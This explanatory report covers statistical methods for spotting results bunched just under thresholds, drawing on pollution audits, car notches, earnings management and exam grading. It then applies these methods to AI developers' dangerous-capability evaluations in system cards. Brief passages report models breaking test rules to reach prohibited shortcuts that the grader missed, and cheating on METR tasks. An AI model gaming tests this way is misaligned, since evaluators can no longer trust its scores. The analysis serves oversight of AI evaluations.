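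- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
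- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules. They hadn't told auditors to expect these visits and didn't use the results to pay or punish anyone, so the visits give a good picture of the old system.

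### From a suspicious shape to a rate of misreporting

One of the pollutants was particulate matter, such as soot and dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These were the readings at plants under the old rules:

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

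The cluster just under the limit in the auditors' column is suspicious on its own, and two innocent explanations can't account for most of it. Plants might spend just enough on pollution control to meet the limit, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, real emissions would cluster under the limit and the back-checks would show the same cluster, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range.

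Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that about 59% were. Across all the air and water pollutants compared, 55.7% of back-check readings were within the limit, and the share in the auditors' reports was 28.8 percentage points higher. Duflo and colleagues therefore say that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. That figure is a difference between two rates, so the number of false passes was somewhat higher if auditors also wrongly reported some clean plants as over the limit. About 44% of readings were really over the limit, so auditors concealed roughly two thirds of the violations.

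Without back-checks, an analyst would have had to estimate the excess mass from the readings outside the suspicious range. For particulates, only 27% of the auditors' readings were outside it, and many of those may also have been false. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, and an analyst could not have inferred from this that the true figure was 59%. With a second set of measurements, the analyst doesn't have to assume how honest readings are distributed.

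The auditors' readings were lower than the back-checks by 0.30 standard deviations on average. A single mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, because a plant's emissions change from day to day. But those changes alone should have made back-checks lower than audits about as often as higher.

Cleaning up for the audit could also explain part of the gap. Plants knew in advance when auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution-control equipment that day and turn it off afterwards, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. Some of the 29% may be accurate readings of unusually clean days. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates and had a much smaller gap.

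### What changed under the new rules

At plants under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 81% less common. The gap in compliance rates between audits and back-checks was about 5 percentage points, compared with 29 under the old rules. Some clustering remained, as auditors still put 39% of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

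Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings of more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

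A plant slightly over the limit faced little risk of a severe penalty, but auditors still reported most particulate readings as just below the limit. Making up a reading cost less than taking one, so even a small advantage was enough to cause bunching. The amount of bunching is therefore a poor guide to how much the reporting party had at stake.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. Some of the changes also wouldn't make much sense alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced back-checks but depended on the plant for next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the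 fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, but there was no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. However, it reached all the auditors in the scheme at once, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules after one of their clients among those plants had received a back-check.

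Higher income alone probably wasn't the cause. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra money either way, but they reported less pollution at the plants that paid them directly.

A second experiment, run alongside the first, increased government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports in a preliminary analysis that inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year per plant. Plants received more citations for violations, but their pollution didn't fall significantly. The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit is still possible.

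Gujarat later adopted much of the audit reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it put them into practice in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The two sets of readings would then agree even if both were false.

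## What else can cause a pile-up, and how can the causes be told apart?

Most of the pollution readings just under the limit in Gujarat were false. Pile-ups at other thresholds came from redesigned products and from teachers who felt sorry for their students. Accounting researchers have argued for years over whether one famous pile-up came from how they drew their histograms.

### Products built to the rule

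The US Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps. A carmaker owes $1,000 on each car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. Fuel-economy labels create smaller steps because they round to whole numbers, so a car rated at 29.5 is labeled 30 and one rated at 29.4 is labeled 29. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers respond to both by fine-tuning ratings so that their cars just qualify for the lower tax or higher label.

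A carmaker whose new model is rated 22.3 can fit tyres that roll more easily, remove weight or change the engine software. If the car then burns less fuel, its new rating of 22.5 is accurate. But a histogram of ratings would have the same gap below 22.5 and surplus above it if carmakers had instead repeated the test until they got a lucky result. Counting results around the threshold therefore can't separate real adjustment from misreporting.

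Makers of AI chips have also designed products around a legal limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached a certain processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with its data transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia hadn't misreported anything, since the A800 really was slower at exchanging data. But its processing power was the same, so the change arguably did little to serve the rule's purpose. In October 2023 the department dropped the transfer-rate condition and set new limits that covered the A800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under them. The A800's transfer rate was also far below the original limit, so an analyst who counted only chips close to that limit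 would have missed it.

The sharpness of a pile-up gives some information about its cause. Suppose a car's fuel economy varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 0.3 miles per gallon, and the carmaker gets only one official test. A car designed to average exactly 22.5 would fail half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it needs an average of

$$22.5 + 1.64 \times 0.3 \approx 23.0.$$

The ratings of such cars would form a smooth hump around 23.0 with no jump at 22.5, just as dropping weak drugs after phase II leaves no jump in phase III results. A sharp jump in a noisy measurement therefore suggests that someone acted after seeing the number. This could still be fairly innocent, since a carmaker that gets 22.4 might fit better tyres and test again, making some of the improvement real and some of it luck. The argument doesn't apply to a chip's transfer rate, which the designer simply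 chooses and which has hardly any noise.

### Company profits just above zero

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few companies report small losses or small falls in earnings, and unusually many report small profits or small rises. They attributed this to earnings management, in which managers steer reported profits towards a target.

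To compare companies of different sizes, Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's earnings by its market value, the total price of its shares. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that this kind of scaling affects the shape of the histogram around zero. Suppose 100 companies lose 1 cent per share and another 100 earn 1 cent per share. Investors pay less for companies that lose money, say 60 cents a share compared with $2. Dividing by the share price turns the losses into −1.7% and the profits into +0.5%. In a histogram with bars 1% wide, all the profitable companies are in the bar just above zero and the bar just below it is empty, even though no company manipulated its earnings.

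Durtschi and Easton also objected that some researchers studied only companies in I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts. If analysts are less likely to follow companies that lose money, small losses will be missing from the data for a reason unrelated to bookkeeping. When Durtschi and Easton plotted earnings per share without dividing by the share price, they found no jump at zero. They concluded that the shape of the distribution is not in itself evidence of earnings management, and made the case again in 2009 with further examples.

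Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that Durtschi and Easton had hidden a real jump. Their histogram of raw earnings in dollars used bars $100,000 wide for every company, whatever its size. Burgstahler and Chuk instead divided about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 into four equal groups by market value and chose a different width for each:

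| Group | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of that value | New bar width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | $7.5 million | 1.33% | $20,000 |
| Second | $50.1 million | 0.20% | $100,000 |
| Third | $235.2 million | 0.04% | $500,000 |
| Largest | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | $2,500,000 |

A company worth $2 billion may be able to shift its profit by a few million dollars. If many such companies turn small losses into small profits, the missing losses are spread across dozens of histogram bars, each $100,000 wide, and no single bar looks unusual. A company worth $7.5 million probably can't shift its profit by even $100,000, so many companies of that size in the bar just below zero couldn't have turned their losses into profits. The smallest companies also supply most of the results close to zero, so they dominate a histogram that pools companies of all sizes.

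With the new widths, there were large jumps at zero in all four groups. Burgstahler and Chuk treat the smallest group as inconclusive, because its distribution peaks just above zero, which could happen without manipulation. The other three jumps can't come from dividing by market value, since these are raw dollar amounts. Burgstahler and Chuk also found jumps in earnings per share at many multiples of 10 cents, with a particularly clear one at $1.00. Durtschi and Easton's explanations concern the difference between profits and losses, so they don't readily explain a jump between 99 cents and a dollar.

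This seems to be the stronger argument, though choosing bar widths after a rival's histogram shows no jump gives researchers a chance to search for widths that produce one. Burgstahler and Chuk did base their widths on something outside the data. Earlier studies had commonly used bars of 0.25% to 0.5% of market value, which is also roughly the size of error that auditors tend to tolerate. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* (2022) used a different method and also concluded that the jump reflects earnings management. A later review by Burgstahler and Chuk, quoted in *Disappearance of the zero earnings discontinuity* (2022), called this "the most simple and complete explanation" of the evidence.

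Even if they are right, the companies needn't have reported anything false. Burgstahler and Chuk's definition of earnings management includes real business decisions as well as accounting choices. A shop that discounts its goods in late December, so that customers buy then instead of in January, has really made those sales. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found signs of unusual business decisions among companies reporting small profits, and his further checks fitted loss avoidance better than an ordinary response to business conditions. Some of the process may start even earlier, when companies set their targets, according to Van der Stede (2015) in *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses*.

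Borrowing may also contribute to a pile-up. *Evidence that financing decisions contribute to the zero-earnings discontinuity* finds a jump at zero in earnings before tax but none in earnings before interest. Some of the jump may therefore come from how much companies borrow and the interest they pay, even if all their reported numbers are correct.

### Teachers who graded their own school's exams

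High school students in New York State take exams called the Regents. During the 2000s they needed at least 65 out of 100 on five core exams for a standard diploma, while some could get a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school graded the exams. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

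Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They first dealt with harmless causes of spikes. On one exam in 2004, for example, 1,820 students scored 77 but only 915 scored 76 and 917 scored 78, because two raw marks converted to 77. The researchers therefore divided such counts by the number of raw marks behind them. Students who fail can retake an exam until they pass, which would create a pile-up without any cheating, so they used only each student's first attempt. Students also can't have aimed for exactly 65, because only graders saw the chart that converted raw marks into final scores.

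Most analysts estimating excess mass have to guess where the suspicious range begins, but here the grading rules defined it. Teachers had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order re-marking for scores between 50 and 54. The number of scores missing from these ranges roughly matched the surplus at and just above the cutoffs. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams.

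The pile-up also differed in shape between subjects, which suggests that graders caused it. In maths and science, a teacher could usually give just enough partial credit to bring a student to exactly 65, and nearly all the surplus was at that score. In English, one extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score, and the surplus was spread between 65 and about 68. Honest correction of marking errors would have moved some scores down as well as up, which doesn't fit the data.

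Newspapers reported on the pattern in February 2011. That May, the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that had just missed a cutoff. In 2012, some New York City schools joined a pilot programme in which teachers from other schools graded the exams at central locations, and by June 2013 all of the city's high schools had switched. The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated:

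| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | about zero | about zero |

The 2012 row is the most convincing, because students in both groups of schools took the same exams in the same month. The schools weren't assigned to the pilot at random, but Dee and colleagues found no major differences between the groups. No school tried central grading without the earlier ban on re-marking, so they can't say whether central grading would have worked alone.

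Teachers don't seem to have done this for their own benefit. In an experiment that linked school bonuses partly to Regents results, teachers inflated 41% of near misses at the schools eligible for bonuses and 44% at the others. Inflation was also more common before the government began judging schools by these exams (60%) than afterwards (42%). Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. An inflated pass raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics.

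So the people who produced the pile-up weren't taking the test, and they gained little from it. An analyst who looked only for parties with money at stake would have missed them.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts something different when the threshold moves or when an outsider repeats the measurement:

| Cause | The threshold moves | An outsider measures again |
|---|---|---|
| Real adjustment | The pile-up follows once there has been time to redesign | The new values pile up too |
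| False reports, or retesting until a pass | The pile-up follows quickly | The new values don't pile up |
| Lenient graders | The pile-up follows quickly | It disappears if the new graders have no reason to be lenient |
| Scaling or sample selection | The pile-up stays where it was | It returns if the analyst treats the data in the same way |

In New York, the threshold moved as the state gradually withdrew the diploma that required only 55. From about 2008, the pile-up at 55 shrank while the one at 65 grew. If a quirk of the scoring scale had caused the pile-ups, they wouldn't have shifted with the graduation rules. But students who studied just enough to pass could also have changed their target, so the shift alone doesn't show that teachers were responsible. Changing who graded the exams did show this, because the students and the cutoff stayed the same.

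Changes in enforcement can also help tell the causes apart. In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened the rules on US companies' financial reporting. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the jump at zero earnings vanished soon afterwards and had not come back. If scaling or sample selection had caused the jump, one of them should have changed around then, and according to Burgstahler and Chuk's account of the study, neither did. This is strong evidence against the artefact explanation. It is less informative about whether managers had been misreporting or making real changes, because a stricter law could discourage both. Other changes also happened around the same time, and the law applied across the country at once, so there is no comparison group like New York's non-pilot schools.

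When there is no rule change to study, analysts can compare the suspicious results with similar ones that carry no stakes, as Adda and colleagues did with the secondary outcomes of drug trials. Burgstahler and Chuk cite three accounting studies that used this approach and found jumps in the earnings figures that managers have reason to care about, but none in closely related figures with the same scaling and selection. One such figure would be earnings over 12 months that straddle two financial years, since it comes from the same accounts but investors don't judge a company by it.

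The comparison fails if people also manipulate results that matter less. Students didn't need the Regents exams in physics, chemistry or advanced maths for a basic diploma, yet teachers inflated an estimated 37% of the scores just below 65 on these exams, compared with 44% on core exams. An analyst who used the optional exams as a baseline would have missed most of the inflation on the core ones. The city's maths and English tests for younger pupils were a better baseline. They also had important cutoffs, but the state graded them centrally, and the distribution of scores was smooth around the cutoffs.

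Repeating the measurement is the most direct way to check whether reported values are true, as the back-checks in Gujarat showed. Given enough cases, it can also expose lucky retesting. If cars truly average 22.3 miles per gallon, with the same test-to-test variation of 0.3 as before, and their makers repeat the test until the result is at least 22.5, each attempt has about a 25% chance of passing, and the passing results average about 22.7. If each car were then independently tested once, the results would average about 22.3. A drop of 0.4 for one car could easily be chance, but an average drop of 0.4 across 50 cars would be unmistakable.

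A repeat test can't reveal a flaw it shares with the original. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Another official test would have given the same clean result, so the difference showed up only in measurements taken on the road. Similarly, a second auditor who applies the same accounting rules will confirm a profit that came from December discounts.

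All methods that look for a break at a threshold also miss favours that don't depend on the threshold. Dee and colleagues point out that their estimate covers only the extra inflation near the cutoffs. If teachers had also added three points to every exam, the whole distribution would have shifted but stayed smooth, and only an independent grader could have noticed.

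## What do AI developers publish that could be checked?

Every check described so far needs a collection of reported results and a known threshold. For AI models, the obvious place to look is the system card, the developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. An outsider can look for bunching only if the card gives both a score and the threshold for that score.

Developers differ in how much they publish about their thresholds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three unusually detailed developer reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. OpenAI also sets thresholds in advance, but Reed and his co-authors thought it could share them more publicly.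 Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, so readers could not tell which scores would be worrying.

Anthropic's cards are therefore the easiest place to start, though they can only show one company's habits.

### Bars and scores in two system cards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with Level 3 safeguards, and for each later Opus model it has had to decide whether the model has reached a threshold that requires further safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's biological weapons programme. Another is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

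The table covers the biology and AI research tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, published in November, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published the following February. It includes the tests for which the card gives both a numeric threshold and a score. If a test has several versions, the table uses the one on which the model did worst. The percentage is the score's distance from the threshold, and a plus sign means the score was past it, on the side that suggests dangerous ability.

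| Test | Bar | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza task | 0.8 | 0.845 (+6%) | 0.79 (−1%) |
| SARS coronavirus task | 0.8 | 0.912 (+14%) | 0.90 (+13%) |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.477 (+116%) | 0.483 (+119%) |
| Bioinformatics questions | 0.623 | 0.732 (+17%) | – |
| Virology trial: score relative to control group | 2× | 1.97× (−2%) | – |
| Virology trial: critical failures | 4.5, later 1.8 | 5.8 (−29%) | 6.6 (−267%) |
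| Hard software problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 (−7%) | 21.24 (−6%) |
| Small AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 (+1%) | 0.612 (+2%) |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 252× (+152%) | 190× (+90%) |
| Forecasting error | 5.3 | 5.71 (−8%) | 5.86 (−11%) |
| Getting better results from a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 (+8%) | 0.975 (+8%) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4× | 16.5× (+313%) | 34× (+750%) |
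| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 19.2 (+60%) | 21.0 (+75%) |
| Writing a compiler: complex tests | 90% | 69.4% (−23%) | 65.8% (−27%) |

(For critical failures and forecasting error, a lower number means a more capable model.)

That makes 26 results, and the model had already passed the bar in 16 of them. Ten results are within 10% of their bar, five on each side. One would hope for an even split, but ten results are far too few for a caliper test. The 10% band is also arbitrary, because 10% of a forecasting error and 10% of a speed-up aren't comparable distances.

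For most of the five near misses, reaching the threshold would have had little consequence. The influenza task's threshold relates to Level 3, and both models already had Level 3 safeguards. The software problems mark a checkpoint on the way to automated research, where the main requirement is a security standard that both models already met. The forecasting test belongs to a group of tests that Anthropic no longer considered useful for ruling anything out, since its models had passed most of them.

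That leaves the virology trial, in which Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had a model's help, and a control group had only the internet. Anthropic registered in advance that an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal of increasing ability. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged 1.97 times the control group's score.

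That number looks suspicious, but it is one result, and Anthropic didn't treat it as a clean pass. It reported that Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, and that ruling out the biological threshold was "less clear" than it would like. In the AI research tests, the closest results in the table are 0.604 and 0.612, both just above the bar of 0.6, which is the unfavourable side. A developer tuning its tests to stay under that bar would have needed only a small change to bring both results below it.

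Scores can also jump over a threshold from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* covers Opus 4.1, a smaller update released between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.1 scored 0.425 on getting better results from a weaker model, sped up language-model training by 2.8×, and passed 7% of the complex compiler tests. Opus 4.5 scored 0.975, 16.5× and 69%. When scores change this much between models, few will land close to a threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

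The software problems are the exception. Opus 4 solved 39.5% of them, Opus 4.1 44%, Opus 4.5 47% and Opus 4.6 slightly over 47%, against a threshold of 50%. Slow progress is a more likely explanation than a company holding its models just under a limit, because little changed when a model reached 50%, but the two would look alike on a chart.

### When the score doesn't settle the decision

A developer has a reason to aim for one side of a threshold only if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic describes its thresholds as reference points. When a model crosses the threshold on a rule-out test, that only means the test can no longer show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide based on all the evidence.

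Anthropic has used this discretion to be stricter than its own threshold. In May 2025 it ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It had decided that the risk would be acceptable if people using the model scored at most 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, which was below the lower threshold, but the company considered it close enough that it could not rule out the need for Level 3 safeguards.

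Caution made sense because the trial was noisy. The average score was 25% in the control group and 63% in the group using Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. Within those ranges, the ratio of the Opus 4 average to the control average could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both thresholds.

Discretion can work in the other direction too. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the bars that Anthropic had set for ruling out automated research, and Anthropic then relied more on its staff's impressions. It surveyed 18 employees, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and set a new bar. It would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below 3×. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, and the median estimate was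 2×.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and set no numerical threshold. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers inconsistent with that view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found they had an easier or different standard in mind, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16 in its summary of the AI research tests.

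Anthropic's follow-up resembles the re-marking of New York exams that had just missed the pass mark. Anthropic doesn't report going back to any of the 11 who said no, and rechecking only the unfavourable answers can only reduce their number. The inconsistent answers were a good reason to ask again, and Anthropic described the whole procedure openly. The follow-up probably didn't change the decision, because five out of 16 is already below the earlier survey's bar of one half, although that survey asked a slightly different question. More importantly, an outside analyst who saw only the figure of 0 out of 16, without the accompanying text, wouldn't know there had been a second round.

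Anthropic also changed who took part. The second survey included people in general research and maintenance roles, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. This is reasonable, but Anthropic acknowledges that people who use a model less may know less about what it can do.

Anthropic has made it matter less whether a model crosses its AI research threshold. A model that does needs Level 3 security, which the Opus models already had, and a written report arguing that the risks from the model pursuing its own goals are acceptably low. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing these reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It did this partly to avoid difficult calls about borderline cases. A developer that has already committed to meeting a threshold's requirements has much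 less reason to aim for a score just below it.

### Fewer fixed numbers in 2026

Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted a comprehensive rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets these thresholds. The new version relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, and drops Anthropic's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

Two cards published after the rewrite summarise their conclusions by comparing models. In the May *System Card* for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In the June card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concludes that the model hasn't crossed the threshold for automated research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test.

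The cutoff in a comparison like this is the other model's score, and a developer could still prefer to land below it. But the cutoff is different for every test and changes whenever the company releases a stronger model. If the card gives both scores, an analyst could measure how far each score falls above or below the stronger model's and pool the results. Models in a cheaper product line should usually score lower anyway, so an excess of scores below the cutoff would be hard to interpret.

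Developers have also declared that their models reached thresholds, as OpenAI did when GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. After such a declaration, the developer gains nothing at that threshold from a low score. The results most worth checking are therefore from models just before a declaration, and each threshold has only a few such results.

### Bars that move and tests that disappear

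Analysts who study z-statistics can rely on 1.96 staying where it is. AI developers revise their bars, sometimes between one model and the next.

The clearest example is the virology trial, where Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 for Opus 4.5 to 1.8 for Opus 4.6. The change favours the developer, because people using a model must now make far fewer mistakes before the result counts as a warning. Anthropic said that, after consulting experts, it considered the lower number more representative of the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. It had warned in November that it might revise the threshold, noting that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless.

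The revision didn't change the outcome for Opus 4.6, since people using it averaged 6.6 critical failures, above both bars. But it does affect any count of near misses, because that average was 47% above the old bar and 267% above the new one. An analyst who used only the latest bars would miss results that were close when the developer first saw them.

The Opus 4.6 card's description of the threshold doesn't include the trial's other bar, twice the control group's score, which Opus 4.5 had missed by 0.03. Anthropic also reports slightly different results for Opus 4.5 in the two cards: an average score of 0.668 with 5.8 critical failures in November, and 0.61 with 5.6 in February, with no explanation beside the new figures. If the control group's score stayed the same, an average of 0.61 would reduce the ratio from 1.97 to 1.80.

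The set of tests also changes from model to model. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic didn't run the small research projects, the staff survey or any trials with human participants, because it considered the model a minor update. For Opus 4.6, it left out biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated and that no longer helped to rule a threshold in or out. It also planned to stop using most of the automated research tests that its models had passed.

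Dropping a test because every new model will pass it is reasonable, but it could create a false sign of gaming. Suppose a developer has 20 tests, and the score on each rises slowly from model to model. The developer keeps reporting a test for another release or two while its score is just below the bar, but soon drops it once the score is just above. After a few releases, the published record will contain more scores just under the bar than just over it, even though nobody tuned anything. Accounting researchers had a similar worry about databases that left out companies with small losses.

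Anthropic removed the results from versions of its code speed-up test that prohibited certain shortcuts, because the scores were too high to believe. The testing software kept prompting the model to look for further improvements, which often led it to break the rules, and the automatic grader didn't detect this. Anthropic concluded that these versions measured a mixture of skill and willingness to disobey, and kept only the version without restrictions. That decision seems right, but a developer that wanted low scores would have more reason to investigate a suspiciously high result than a suspiciously low one.

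Faults can also lower scores. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare results across its autonomy tests and found grading failures and problems with the format of submitted answers. The company didn't think these faults affected its overall assessment, because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score.

### How far testing choices can move a score

For its automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots of each model, taken at different points in training and including some with the usual safeguards removed, and reported the highest score from any of them. An economist who reports the best of several analyses helps her own case. In a rule-out test, the same kind of selection makes the test harder to pass, because a higher score makes the model look more dangerous.

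The choice between an average and a maximum can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic reported an average score of 0.45 for Opus 4 on a set of difficult biology questions. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question would have given 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because someone misusing the model couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is reasonable for this test, and the system card gives both numbers, so readers can see how much the choice affects the score.

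The tools a model is given also affect which thresholds it passes. Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard set-up and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Both results pass the official threshold of 100, but only the experimental one exceeds speed-ups of 200 and 300, which Anthropic estimates represent about eight and 40 hours of expert work, respectively. Anthropic took the difference between the two results as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance.

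Even the format of the questions can change the conclusion. The virology questions with images come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which required them to pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so o3 was better. The easier version may have been too close to its ceiling to show the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have been avoiding it.

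In trials with people, the length of the trial can affect the result. Participants in the virology trials had two days for Opus 4, four for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. The reported ratios imply that the control group scored about 0.27 in the two-day trial and 0.34 in the four-day one. Dividing the Opus 4.5 group's score by the earlier control score would give a ratio of 2.4 instead of 1.97. That comparison would be unfair, because the Opus 4.5 group had the extra time too, but it shows how easily a result so close to 2 could have been above it.

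Outside testers' results also depend on how they run and score a test. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

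Neither case is evidence of threshold gaming, because the testers published all of these figures and weren't the ones releasing the models. But the gaps are much larger than the distance between most of Anthropic's near misses and their thresholds. A developer that wanted a lower score might therefore not need to rerun a test. It could choose a stricter way of counting or simpler software, and the result might fall too far below the threshold to count as a near miss.

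### What the reports leave out

An outsider who wants to judge such choices needs to know what they were. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and several of them bear directly on strategic testing:

- which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out
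- how the developer drew out the model's best performance
- whether a score is an average or a maximum, how uncertain it is and how many runs it comes from
- what happened under other testing conditions
- what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance

Some of this information could help people misuse a model. STREAM lets the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them.

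STREAM's criteria are about reporting, so a developer could meet all of them with a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about selective disclosure. They cite research showing that companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model to get high scores on particular public benchmarks. They say only that similar problems could arise in safety testing in future.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the team settled disagreements as a group. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. These totals combine reports with different strengths, so individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented tests in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports met about half of the applicable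 criteria at least partly, while no test in Google DeepMind's report met more than five of 19.

All three reports lacked a full account of elicitation, a sample question for each test and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues don't list the number of runs among the most notable gaps. STREAM combines the number of runs with uncertainty in a single criterion, and the companies varied in how they reported uncertainty. For the virology questions, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals.

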